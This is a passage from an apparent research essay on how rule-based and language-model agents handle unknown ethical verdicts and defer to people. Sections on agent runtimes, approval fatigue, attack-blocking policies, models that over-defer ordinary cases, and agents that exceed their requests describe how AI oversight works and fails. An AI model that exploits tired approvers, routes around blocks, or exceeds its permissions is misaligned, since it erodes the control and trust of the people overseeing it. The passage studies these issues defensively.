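Robin judges Little John ethical only if Little John did something that Robin would have chosen himself. Little John gave to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich, so Robin judges him "unethical". Cointe and colleagues then repeat the judgement using Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the verdict changes to "ethical". The two men disagreed about who was poor, and Robin could have found this out by asking. In the model, an agent can use another agent's beliefs to judge them, but the model doesn't specify how it would obtain those beliefs.

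Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, argues that a legal program should not be allowed to leave a case undecided. In one example, a minor has killed someone. One law requires the punishment of killers, and another forbids punishing minors. The encoding that Wright proposes for this case records any exception made to either law. Without a further constraint, it has three answer sets. The minor should be punished in one and should not be in another, while the third suspends both laws and contains no verdict. Wright removes the third with these lines (I have written `punish` for Wright's `p`):

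```
:- not ruling.
ruling :- punish.
ruling :- -punish.
```

When no verdict follows, the care robot's program asks a person, whereas Wright's constraint excludes any answer set without a verdict. The reason for the constraint comes from Kant's philosophy of law, in which public authorities exist to settle disputes about rights. If the law doesn't determine whether to punish the minor, then both punishing and not punishing are wrongful coercion. This is a good argument about how a trial should end, but it is less convincing for a machine that may lack a piece of evidence.

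In another of Wright's examples, someone shoots an attacker dead after trying to retreat. Wright's final program derives that the shooting was permitted as self-defence. If we delete the fact that the shooter retreated, the program can no longer derive self-defence. Without the constraint, it would then have one answer set in which the shooting is forbidden and another with no verdict. The constraint eliminates the second, so the program derives that the shooting was forbidden. A court that presumes innocence should not draw this conclusion, because nobody has shown that the shooter failed to retreat.

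Wright gives people a role when laws conflict. The program lists each consistent outcome together with the law that has to give way. In the self-defence example, established criminal law determines which outcome is right, and the programmer then adds an exception to the rule against murder. Someone has to resolve the conflict in this way before the machine can rely on the result, but the program has no rule for suspending action until then.

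### Looking, knocking and waiting

The epistemic situation calculus, a logic of action and knowledge, directly distinguishes what is false from what the agent hasn't checked. It tracks all the situations the agent considers possible, and the agent can rule some out by observing the world.

In a 2021 application to machine ethics, a car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. It can continue straight, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve into a side road. Two other people are crossing the side road, but the car has no information about them. If it first uses its action for sensing what is on the left, it will detect them and can compare one death with two. Otherwise, it would be choosing between a certain death and a road that might be empty.

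This is a very brief form of deferral, since the car waits to decide until it knows more. It doesn't involve another person, and in this kind of emergency there would be no time to ask one.

Meyer and Inclezan designed a planning agent called APIA, whose norms are written in the policy language AOPL. APIA uses both negations to keep track of whether a plan complies with its policy:

```
a causes -auth_compliance(strong) if not permitted(a)
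a causes -auth_compliance(weak) if -permitted(a)
```

An agent complies strongly with a policy if all its actions are explicitly permitted, and weakly if none are explicitly forbidden. The agent can therefore recognise an action that the policy doesn't cover. It then responds according to which of six modes its controller has selected.

In Meyer and Inclezan's example, Alice wants to greet Bob in his office. The policy permits her to greet him if he isn't busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked. She sets out believing that he isn't busy, but on the way she sees that he is. Her original plan now has no verdict, because the policy neither permits nor forbids greeting a busy colleague without knocking.

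The modes accept different plans. The table, derived from Meyer and Inclezan's definitions, shows what Alice does if her only ways of greeting Bob are of the kind named in the column heading.

| Mode | Explicitly permitted | Not covered by the policy | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Greets him | Waits | Waits |
| Cautious | Greets him | Greets him | Waits |
| Subordinate | Greets him | Greets him | Waits |
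| Best effort | Greets him | Greets him | Greets him |
| Subordinate when possible | Greets him | Greets him | Greets him |
| Utilitarian | Greets him | Greets him | Greets him |

The cautious and best-effort modes also prefer a permitted plan if there is one, so in the original example Alice would stop and knock in either mode. To implement this preference, Meyer and Inclezan gave the agent an extra action called `ignore_not_permitted`, which it has to perform alongside any act that lacks a permission. The solver then looks for the plan that uses this action least often. (The utilitarian mode ignores the policy altogether and has little to do with the moral theory of that name.)

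Only an agent in paranoid mode refrains from acts that its policy doesn't cover. If we delete the rule about knocking, a paranoid Alice finds no acceptable plan and waits until her environment changes. She doesn't tell anyone why she is waiting, so neither Bob, who could invite her in, nor her employer, who could extend the policy, knows there is a problem.

### Safe, Normal and Risky agents

In 2023 Charles Harders and Daniela Inclezan proposed three simpler modes for agents with AOPL policies. As Tummala and Inclezan describe them, a Safe agent first maximises the percentage of its actions that are explicitly permitted, and then looks for a short plan. A Normal agent reverses these priorities. Neither agent takes forbidden actions. A Risky agent takes the shortest plan and ignores the policy, though it doesn't break rules for the sake of it.

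The Safe agent's program includes these lines, where `p_sa` is the percentage of explicitly permitted actions and `l` is the length of the plan:

```
#maximize {N@2 : p_sa(N)}
#minimize {N@1 : l(N)}
```

The number after `@` is the priority. An underspecified action lowers the plan's percentage, so the plan ranks below any plan with a higher percentage. The program doesn't exclude the action or refer it to anyone. If every available plan consists of actions that the policy doesn't mention, they all have a percentage of zero, and the Safe agent carries out the shortest plan.

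*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* lets a human controller switch modes while a plan is under way. It also adds subgoals, so that an agent can complete part of a task when it can't complete all of it. The revised programs rank plans in this order:

| Priority | Safe | Normal | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Subgoals reached | Subgoals reached | Subgoals reached |
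| Second | Percentage explicitly permitted | Short plan | Short plan |
| Third | Percentage underspecified | Percentage underspecified | None |
| Lowest | Short plan | Percentage explicitly permitted | None |

In Normal mode, if two plans reach the same subgoals in the same number of steps, the printed program ranks the one with more underspecified actions higher, even if every action in the other is explicitly permitted. This contradicts the accompanying description of the mode, so it may be a mistake. It would be easy to miss, because the example given with the program could not reveal it.

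That example is a robot in a mine with nine locations, each with a low, medium or high risk. The robot has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order. The Safe robot must keep to low-risk locations, and the Normal robot may also enter medium-risk ones. In the main scenario, the Safe robot needs 14 steps, the Normal robot 12 and the Risky robot 7. The Safe robot takes longer because it has to walk around a location that the Normal robot can cross. The Risky robot saves time by collecting the silver first.

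These plan lengths don't show how the modes handle an unknown verdict. All the norms printed for the mine are obligations to refrain from something, such as not collecting silver before gold. None of them grants or denies permission for an action. Every move is therefore underspecified with respect to permission, and the two percentages are the same for every plan. The Safe and Normal robots behave differently only because they have different obligations about risk.

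To test the unknown case, the mine would need some explicit permissions. For example, the policy could permit the northern tunnel, forbid the southern one and have no rule for a shorter middle one. A Safe robot should then take the northern tunnel. If a rockfall blocked it, the robot would take the middle tunnel without asking.

The planners already compute what they would need in order to ask. Since they assume policies with one answer set per state, a rule like the care robot's would be enough:

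`ask_human :- occurs(A,I), not permitted(A,I), not -permitted(A,I).`

Here `occurs(A,I)` means that the plan contains action A at step I. In the mine example as published, this rule would apply to every step, so the controller would soon stop reading the questions.

In another scenario, a robot has no acceptable action left. The Safe robot has collected the gold, and the silver is next to it in a medium-risk location. The robot waits indefinitely unless the controller switches it to Normal. After collecting the silver, it gets stuck again until the controller switches it to Risky. The robot has no information that its mode can change and no way to request a change. A person can help only by noticing that the robot has stopped and switching its mode, which relaxes a whole set of norms at once. In Risky mode, the robot may ignore the order of the ores as well as the danger.

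### Penalties for broken rules

Tummala and Inclezan thought that Risky agents needed a better way to choose between bad plans. A rescue vehicle may have to break a traffic rule, but it should not treat speeding as equivalent to running people over. They extended AOPL so that each rule in a policy can have a penalty, and changed the planner to consider the total penalty.

In their traffic example, a car wants to get from location 6 to location 1 on a small street grid. Penalties range from one to three points. Three of the possible plans have four moves each, so a Risky agent of the 2023 kind would regard them as equally good. Adding up the printed penalties separates them:

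| Plan | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Drive on while pedestrians are crossing | 3, or 6 if a later light is red |
| Enter a closed street, then drive at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | 6 |
| Enter the same street, then drive at 45 mph | 3 |

The third plan is clearly better than the second, but it ties with the first if the light isn't red, because endangering pedestrians and entering a closed street both carry a three-point penalty. Tummala and Inclezan say they chose the scale only for illustration, and they later refine the penalties for pedestrians and school buses. In practice, they would leave the numbers to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

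In experiments in two domains, the penalties led to better plans than the 2023 framework did. In the traffic domain, the new planner selected the best driving speed and avoided actions that could harm people. The old planner considered only the number of moves, so it had no basis for choosing between speeds. The new planner also ran faster in some cases.

Actions with unknown verdicts receive no penalty, because only breaking a rule adds points. One traffic rule permits the car to cross an intersection on green, another permits it to drive on yellow, and a third forbids crossing on red. Suppose the light has failed and we delete its colour from the program. None of the three rules applies, so crossing is underspecified and adds nothing to the penalty total, just as if the light were green. A human driver would probably slow down, but the planner could do the same only if someone wrote a rule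 for broken lights.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that uses penalties to schedule nurses for a month under 20 policies. The penalty for leaving a shift understaffed is five points plus one for each missing nurse. Splitting up a nurse's two days off adds three points, as does going against a nurse's stated preference. One nurse, Zelda, gets the day shifts she prefers and days off that start on Saturday, as she wanted. Another, Howard, has no recorded preferences, and his schedule mixes early mornings, evenings and nights.

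Howard may be happy with this, or perhaps nobody asked him. The program treats the two cases alike because it contains no preference of Howard's for an assignment to violate. If we deleted Zelda's preference for day shifts, she could get night shifts too without violating a preference. To tell the two cases apart, a scheduler would need a separate entry for whether Howard had answered the question, like the care robot's `asked`.

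Merhout and Inclezan's main contribution is a program that explains the schedule. When a user asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program constructs an alternative in which the nurse doesn't have that shift and checks whether it leads to something undesirable, such as an understaffed ward. If it does, the program explains that the original assignment avoided that outcome. Merhout and Inclezan based the method on research on how people explain things to one another, which suggests that we usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

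These explanations could help Howard find out why he is working on Friday night. But he would have to ask, and by then the schedule would already exist. The software can report a violated policy but not a missing preference, so its explanation might mention the ward's needs without revealing that nobody had recorded Howard's.

### What the evaluations measured

In 2006, before any of these programs appeared, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that robots ask for guidance when their reasoning fails. In their example, as Dyoub and colleagues retell it, two robots look after two patients, one on life support and the other in need of expensive pain medication, and a theorem prover checks what the robots should do under various ethical codes.

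With permission by default, however, the reasoning almost never fails in that sense. The program permits any act it can't prove impermissible, so the robot has no failure to report. To add a request for guidance to Berreby and colleagues' framework, a programmer would first have to separate acts the program has shown to be harmless from acts it has no information about.

We can't tell from the evaluations how much difference such a change would make. Ganascia, Berreby and colleagues, Cointe and colleagues, and Wright demonstrate their programs on a few constructed cases. Dyoub and colleagues trained their chatbot rules on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations for later. The mining simulation's evaluation measured how long the software took to find a plan, which in one scenario was about 1.7 seconds for the Safe robot and 0.2 seconds for the Risky one. Six people also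 tried its interface, and all gave the top rating for ease of changing modes. Tummala and Inclezan compared the quality of plans and the time needed to compute them. Merhout and Inclezan surveyed people about the explanations.

None of these studies measured how often a verdict was unknown, what the agent did in those cases, or whether a person would have decided differently. An experiment could start with complete patient records for which doctors agree on the right action. The researchers would delete entries at random, run the program on what is left, and compare its actions with the doctors' verdicts on the full records. They could count how often the program acted wrongly because an entry was missing, and how often it waited when the missing entry would have made no difference. To test whether asking helps, they would also have to put the program's questions to nurses on a working ward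 and count how many get a useful answer in time.

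## When an unknown verdict should go to a person

A system defers well if it hands over the cases it would get wrong, keeps the ones it would get right, and does so early enough for a person to help. A robot that asks about every request saves nobody any work, and one that never asks makes all its mistakes alone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of AI agents, therefore scores their questions on both counts. Precision (P) is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall (R) is the share of real obstacles that the agent asks about. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

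F = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks fifty questions per task as a precaution has near-zero precision and therefore a near-zero score.

How cautious a system should be depends on what a mistake costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule. Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs *c_w*, and a question costs *c_l* in somebody's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, so asking is cheaper if

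*p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*

If a mistake is four times as bad as having to ask a question, the system should ask a person whenever it is less than 75 per cent likely to be right. If a wrongful disclosure is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent. These thresholds apply only if the person who answers is always right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested eight language models on ordinary decisions, such as predicting hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate its information was and estimated the accuracy at which it would hand over half of its cases. This accuracy was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and over 100 per cent for two other models, which tended to hand over cases even when their information was very accurate. They also gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save, and these models handed over between 68 and 98 per cent of them. They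 interpret this as recognition of moral uncertainty, which is doubtful for the two models that also hand over most ordinary cases.

The timing of the handoff also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a question exceeded the AI's abilities, people who took over could on average make up for the AI's shortcomings, although the chats took longer. They were much less effective once the customer had become upset. A care robot should probably tell a nurse about a blank record when the daughter first asks, before repeated refusals can upset her.

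People also get tired of answering. The modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that a system that asks more can be less safe, because every question uses some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain the decline.

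### Matching the response to the cause

The `ask_human` rule detects that a verdict is missing, but the programmer chooses what happens next. We can separate the trigger from the response:

```
unsettled :- not K permitted(disclose), not K -permitted(disclose).
look_up :- unsettled, missing_fact.
tell_author :- unsettled, silent_rule.
refer :- unsettled, conflict.
```

The surrounding software supplies the last condition in each of the three response rules. It can find missing facts and silent rules by trying every way of completing the record, and it can find conflicts by searching for two applicable rules with opposite verdicts.

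If a fact is missing, the robot should look for it, add it to the program and run the program again. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use a similar method for AI agents at Google. When a user tells an agent to complete the items on a to-do list, nobody can say in advance which actions this requires, so their software leaves a hole in the agent's policy and fills it only after the agent has fetched the list.

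If the policy has no rule for the case, the robot should report this to the policy's author. The daughter is still waiting, so someone also has to decide her case tonight. The author's answer should then become a rule, or the robot will ask the same question tomorrow. Automating this step is risky because a tired user could settle many later cases with one click. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a user who receives a question can choose to "always allow this pattern", and the software then adds a permanent rule that takes priority.

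If two norms conflict, the question should go to someone who can overrule at least one of them. A nurse can say whether the patient signed a form, but can't decide whether a court order outweighs the hospital's policy.

When a record is blank, a fact may be missing and the rule may also fail to cover the case. The robot should look for the form first, and report the gap in the rule only if it finds that nobody asked the patient.

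The wording of the question also matters. "Did the patient sign a form on admission?" is better than "Allow disclosure?" because it asks for the missing fact. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest approval prompts offer only "allow" and "deny", which gives a nurse no way to supply that fact. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear.

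### Asking every time or looking first

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the order of these steps can matter. Suppose a hospital's robots receive 1,000 requests, and 200 come out unknown. Of those 200, 120 are missing a fact, 60 have no rule in the policy, and 20 involve conflicting norms. A lookup settles 100 of the 120 missing-fact cases.

| | Ask every time | Look up first |
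|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 0 | 120 |
| Questions about missing facts | 120 | 20 |
| Questions about silent rules | 60 | 60 |
| Questions about conflicts | 20 | 20 |
| Total questions | 200 | 100 |

If each question takes three minutes, looking first cuts the staff's work from ten hours to five. It may also improve their answers. Suppose that staff get 6 per cent of their answers wrong when they face 200 questions, and 2 per cent when they face 100. Asking every time then produces 12 wrong answers, while looking first produces 2. But some of the forms the robot finds will be out of date. If they cause 5 wrong verdicts, looking first still produces fewer errors, 7 against 12. If they cause more than 10, the robot should ask every time, or at least check the date on the form.

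If the 60 cases without a rule involve only four kinds of act, four new rules would settle them and further reduce the number of questions, to about 40 in the next 1,000 requests.

### Forced choices

Unlike the robot discussed so far, the care robot in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) can't wait for an answer. It serves three patients in separate rooms, and at each decision it can either answer a request or recharge its battery. Once it starts charging, it can't stop until the battery is full. A request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation, but the robot isn't told which. The designers withhold this because patients might otherwise call every request urgent.

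The robot must answer urgent requests. If a request is minor and the battery is too low for the trip there and back to the charger, it must recharge. With a low battery, part of its program would be

```
urgent or minor.
battery_low.
-permitted(charge) :- urgent.
-permitted(answer) :- minor, battery_low.
```

One answer set forbids charging and the other forbids answering, so the program doesn't settle whether either act is forbidden. Asking the patient would defeat the purpose of withholding the information. Baum and colleagues propose weighting each possible case by its probability and the importance of the principle that applies to it. For example, if 10 per cent of requests are urgent and the duty to answer them has a weight of 20, that duty scores 2. The duty to recharge applies in the other 90 per cent of cases and has a weight of 1, so it scores 0.9, and the robot answers. These weights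 are invented, and in practice somebody would have to defend them. A more cautious version makes the robot answer if there is any chance that the request is urgent.

Baum and colleagues also point out that a robot can't always both keep operating and perform only permissible acts. If equally important principles together rule out every option, the robot has to stop operating or do something impermissible. They avoid this by requiring principles that always leave at least one permissible option, and don't settle what a robot should do in a true dilemma.

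Waiting therefore needs rules of its own, like any other act:

```
-permitted(wait) :- patient_in_danger.
fallback :- unsettled, -permitted(wait).
```

People should choose the fallback in advance, and it makes sense to prefer reversible acts. A robot that has kept a diagnosis secret can still disclose it later, but it can't take back a disclosure. In an emergency this preference may not help, since a death and a harmful injection are both irreversible. The robot should call someone even if it has to act before they answer.

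Asking is also an act that can be forbidden. If the robot asks the daughter whether her mother agreed to share a cancer diagnosis, it has disclosed the diagnosis. The program needs a rule about whom it may ask and what the question may reveal.

Sometimes the problem is only an oversight in the policy. Suppose it obliges the robot to resuscitate a patient but contains no explicit permission to do so. A rule that asks about every act without a stated permission would make the robot check whether it may do what it must do. One more line prevents this:

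`permitted(X) :- obl(X), not -permitted(X).`

The last condition keeps the program from resolving real conflicts. If the patient has signed an order against resuscitation and the policy therefore forbids it, the program does not derive the permission, and the conflict between the duty and the prohibition can go to a doctor.

### Coerced consent

All of these responses depend on the program returning "unknown", which it can do only for gaps that its vocabulary can express. Suppose the daughter has threatened to stop visiting unless her mother signs the consent form. The form is genuine and the record is correct, so the program derives `permitted(disclose)` and the robot discloses the diagnosis. The program has no predicate for coercion, so no answer set can represent the possibility that the consent is invalid.

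This is a serious objection, because a system can look excellent if we evaluate only its unknown verdicts. In the invented example, suppose 30 of the 800 definite verdicts are wrong for reasons like this. Then 130 cases need a person, the 30 wrong verdicts and the 100 unknown ones that a lookup can't settle. A robot that tries a lookup first asks about only those 100, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 100/130, or 77 per cent. Asking about every unknown verdict lowers precision to 50 per cent and leaves recall unchanged, because neither procedure sends the 30 wrong verdicts to a person.

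One reply is that we can write permissions as defeasible rules, which allow exceptions:

```
permitted(disclose) :- consents, not ab(consent).
ab(consent) :- coerced.
```

This doesn't help until somebody writes the second line, because without it the program never derives `ab(consent)` and the permission still follows. Even with that line, someone has to record that the patient was coerced. If we instead required `-coerced` in the first rule, the robot would ask until staff had ruled out coercion. But a programmer who hasn't thought of coercion won't write that condition either. The same is true of other problems, such as a consent form in a language the patient can't read.

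Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, provide some evidence of how a missing concept affects decisions. They use answer-set programming to control which tools an AI agent may use. One of their rules admits a tool if `not deny_tool` holds, and they warn that a missing exception can produce a wrong decision. They also wrote the policy as conventional code, then removed the part that deals with combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending something to an outside service. The weakened version still judged all 12 single actions correctly, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight combinations.

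Another reply is to grant narrower permissions. The hospital could require that the consent name the daughter and the diagnosis, and that the patient sign it with no relative in the room. If the daughter was at the bedside during the signing, the conditions for permission would not be met, so the robot would ask, and a nurse might notice the pressure. But the robot would also ask about many harmless cases.

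Several recent systems for AI agents work this way. *ActGov* (2026) gives an agent only the minimum permissions for its task and then checks each action against further rules. With *Sapien*, an agent refunding a payment may send money only to a sender and in an amount that it has found in the transaction history. Tiffany and colleagues tested such policies assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. The policies ruled out 93–95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85 per cent on another with longer tasks. On the longer tasks, a simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many.

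So narrow permissions can prevent some harms that nobody listed, but not all of them. If the daughter made her threat the day before, her mother might sign alone and still meet every condition. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request leads to a wide policy, which may permit harmful actions. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked.

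A third reply is to audit the rules. Ravindran and Deochake recommend checking that the tests exercise every rule, and deliberately changing rules to see whether any test fails. Both methods use only the predicates already in the program, so neither would reveal that coercion is missing. Their suggestion to have outsiders write test scenarios is more promising, since an outsider might think of a threatened patient. The complete *ToolGuardian* policy classified all 20 of its runtime scenarios correctly, but the same designers wrote the scenarios and the rules.

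The hospital could also check a random sample of definite verdicts. If staff review 80 of the 800, they will find about three of the 30 mistakes on average, provided that they talk to the patients, because the records look fine. And it could give staff a way to object without naming a reason:

`permitted(disclose) :- consents, not concern.`

If a nurse senses that something is wrong and enters `concern`, the program can no longer derive the permission, so the robot asks a person. In the Alibaba experiment, people who stepped in before the software called them could resolve customers' problems and partly reverse the customers' frustration. Letting people intervene on their own initiative is probably the best available remedy, but it fails if nobody notices the coercion.

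### Allow, prompt or deny

AI agents built on language models raise similar questions, because they can send emails, edit files and run commands. Their developers often add a runtime, a layer of software that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Many runtimes have three outcomes that look like yes, no and unknown but usually mean something different.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. It first denies actions that are on a fixed list of dangerous ones or that its current mode or task excludes. It then checks the rules of the host (the application that contains the agent) and of the mode, and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it prompts the user when the tool is marked as requiring confirmation, and otherwise allows the action. This last step permits actions by default, although the accompanying text describes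 the procedure as conservative and as blocking actions when authority is ambiguous. A rule can also require a prompt, so a prompt doesn't show that a verdict was missing.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its runtime can permit an action, deny it or defer it until a person approves, but it denies any action that no policy covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design closer to the care robot's program. The design applies the rules that deny actions, then the rules that allow them, and sends any action that no rule covers to a person.

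| Runtime or design | If no rule covers the action | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentao | Allows it, unless the tool requires confirmation | The user, if there is a prompt |
| Faramesh | Denies it | Nobody has to decide |
| Deny, allow, then ask | Holds it back | The user |
| Sapien | Denies it | The agent, which tries something else |

*Sapien* returns denials to the agent to avoid burdening the user. Claude Code's automatic mode also lets the agent look for another route after a block, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. This spares people many routine questions, but the experiment with paid testers gives little reason to trust the manual approvals that follow. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. People may judge better if they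 get fewer questions about larger decisions.

Some agents run with nobody to ask. In one *Agentao* example, a program writes a daily digest on a schedule. The host decides in advance which tools the agent may use and how many steps it may take, and if the agent can't finish, the run ends with an error that an operator can investigate. In another example, the agent answers customers' support tickets. According to the text, doubtful replies would go to a person for review, but the printed rule allows a reply if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and denies it otherwise. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how often the runtime prompts a person or whether the prompts help.

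### An experiment with financial decisions

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, did measure deferral, at the bank Santander's AI laboratory. They generated artificial banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, each with a risk score, a score for how complete the file was, and possible warning flags. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, decline, defer or escalate each case and explain why.

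In one version, the model had only a written policy. The other version added checks outside the model, including fixed rules called gates. If a file was less than 15 per cent complete, a gate deferred the case before it reached the model. Another gate escalated any transaction over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. The gates matched the response to the cause, as the care robot should. Each version handled 300 cases under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,400.

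In the experiment, a deferral counted as empty if it lacked specific details or didn't explain why those details prevented a decision. A typical example is "Further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation." A deferral written by a gate states how complete the file is, what the minimum is, and that more documents would resolve the case.

| | Written policy only | With gates and other checks |
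|---|---|---|
| Empty deferrals, normal files | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Empty deferrals, information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Correct decisions, normal files | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Correct decisions, information removed | 33.1% | 38.8% |

In these numbers, deferrals written by a gate count as perfect by definition. About 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model wrote itself in the second version were empty, so the checks did not improve the model's own explanations. For normal files, the drop from 27.3 to 7.4 per cent is not statistically significant (p = 0.162), because the model with only a written policy rarely deferred. The drop is significant when information is missing (p = 0.004).

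de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González emphasise that, with information removed, deferrals stayed informative while accuracy collapsed. But they fixed the correct decisions before removing the information. A system that deferred because documents had disappeared could therefore count as wrong, even if deferring was the sensible response. Accuracy on the full file is a poor measure of whether a system defers when it should.

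In another test, more useful for this purpose, they cut the completeness score to 10 per cent in 60 of the 300 cases and counted how many of the 60 the system then deferred or escalated when it had done neither before. The figure was 35 per cent for the written policy alone and 55 per cent for the version with checks. Cases that the system had already deferred or escalated count as failures, so both figures may understate how often it handed over an incomplete file. Removing the option to defer lowered the second figure only to 50 per cent, three cases fewer, presumably because the system could still escalate.

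## Language models that supply the facts and rules

Until now a programmer has written the care robot's rules, and staff have entered facts such as `consents.` by hand. But hospitals write their policies in English, and patients' files are mostly free text. Researchers therefore increasingly use a language model to turn a policy into rules, or a case into predicates, from which the solver draws the conclusion. The solver applies the rules the same way every time, and people can inspect the facts and rules behind each verdict. But the solver can return "unknown" only if the model doesn't fill in information missing from the patient's record.

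### How the blank record disappears

Suppose nobody has asked the patient about disclosure, and the only relevant entry in her file is a nurse's note: "Told patient her daughter is visiting. She seemed pleased." The model should give the solver neither `consents.` nor `refuses.` If it treats her pleasure as agreement, it adds `consents.`, and if it treats the lack of a signed consent form as a refusal, it adds `refuses.` Either way, the solver returns a definite verdict that looks the same as one based on a signed form.

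The model can also lose the distinction between unknown and false when it translates the policy. "Disclosure is not allowed if the patient has refused" should become `-permitted(disclose) :- refuses.` "Disclosure is not allowed without consent" is harder to translate. A model could reasonably write `-permitted(disclose) :- not consents.`, which prohibits disclosure whenever the record is blank. The policy might also say, "If disclosure is not allowed, tell the relative that the patient has refused." The condition in this rule needs strong negation, because with `not permitted(disclose)` the rule also applies to patients nobody has asked.

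| What the model adds to the original program | Verdict if nobody asked the patient | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | Asks a person |
| `consents.` | Permitted | Discloses |
| `refuses.` | Forbidden | Stays silent |
| `-permitted(disclose) :- not consents.` | Forbidden | Stays silent |
| `say_refused :- not permitted(disclose).` | Unknown | Asks a person, but also tells the daughter that her mother refused |

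All five programs run without an error message. The hospital could catch the bad rules by testing them on all four combinations of `consents` and `refuses`. This would not catch an invented fact, so the software could also require the model to quote the line in the file that supports each fact. A nurse who reads "She seemed pleased" could then see how weak the evidence is.

### Four readings of "not"

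Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether language models can follow a particular reading of negation when the prompt specifies one. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, generates small logic programs and puts them into English, with sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". The model then has to answer whether some proposition holds: definitely yes, definitely no, or cannot be determined. The four readings are:

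- SLDNF, Prolog's version of negation as failure, in which the search for a proof may never end.
- The well-founded semantics, in which a proposition can be undefined.
- Credulous reasoning, which accepts whatever is in at least one answer set.
- Skeptical reasoning, which accepts whatever is in every answer set.

The readings agree on programs without loops. They can come apart when a proposition depends on its own negation, as in this example:

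```
a :- b.
b :- not c.
c :- not d.
d :- not b.
```

The program has no answer set, so the answer to `a` is no on the credulous reading and trivially yes on the skeptical reading. Under the well-founded semantics, `a` is undefined, and Prolog's search loops forever.

The main test used 120 programs. The four readings agree on 30 of them and differ on the other 90. Solvers computed the correct answers. Each program appeared once with each reading and once with no reading specified, for a total of 600 prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt named a reading.

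| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |

The well-founded column is the most relevant to the care robot because the well-founded semantics has a third truth value, undefined. o4-mini's mistakes there follow a pattern in which it correctly identifies a proposition as undefined because of a loop, but then treats whatever depends on that proposition as false. A robot that reasoned this way would correctly classify the patient's consent as unknown, but then conclude that disclosure was not permitted.

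When the correct answer was "undefined", Llama3-8B gave a definite yes or no 74 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 71 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was better than its score suggests. In about 80 per cent of these cases it reached "undefined" along the way, but often overrode this conclusion or phrased it in a way the scoring software missed.

The two weakest models got 78 and 81 per cent correct on the programs where all the readings agree, but only between 30 and 52 per cent on the others. Some correct answers were also lucky. On the 30 programs with no answer set, Llama3-8B got 25 skeptical questions right but only 2 of the corresponding credulous questions, and it never mentioned that there was no answer set. All three open models changed their answers on more than half of the questions when Bao and colleagues only reordered the rules.

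The most encouraging result is that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 prompts that specified no reading. Both answered "yes" if the program had at least one answer set and every answer set contained the proposition, and "cannot be determined" otherwise. This amounts to K combined with a check that an answer set exists, the test the care robot needs before it discloses anything. It matches none of the four readings, so a hospital that wants this behavior should still specify it.

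The perfect scores are for artificial programs of a single size. More importantly, NAF-Bench covers only default negation and has no programs with anything like `-permitted`, so a perfect score does not show that a model can tell "not known to be permitted" from "known not to be permitted".

### Leaving the conclusion to a solver

Bao and colleagues also tested two ways of helping the open models on 44 further programs under the well-founded semantics. One was a prompt that made the model state the value of every proposition (true, false or undefined) before answering. The other made the model translate the English sentences into a logic program, which a solver then evaluated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting unreadable ones as wrong.

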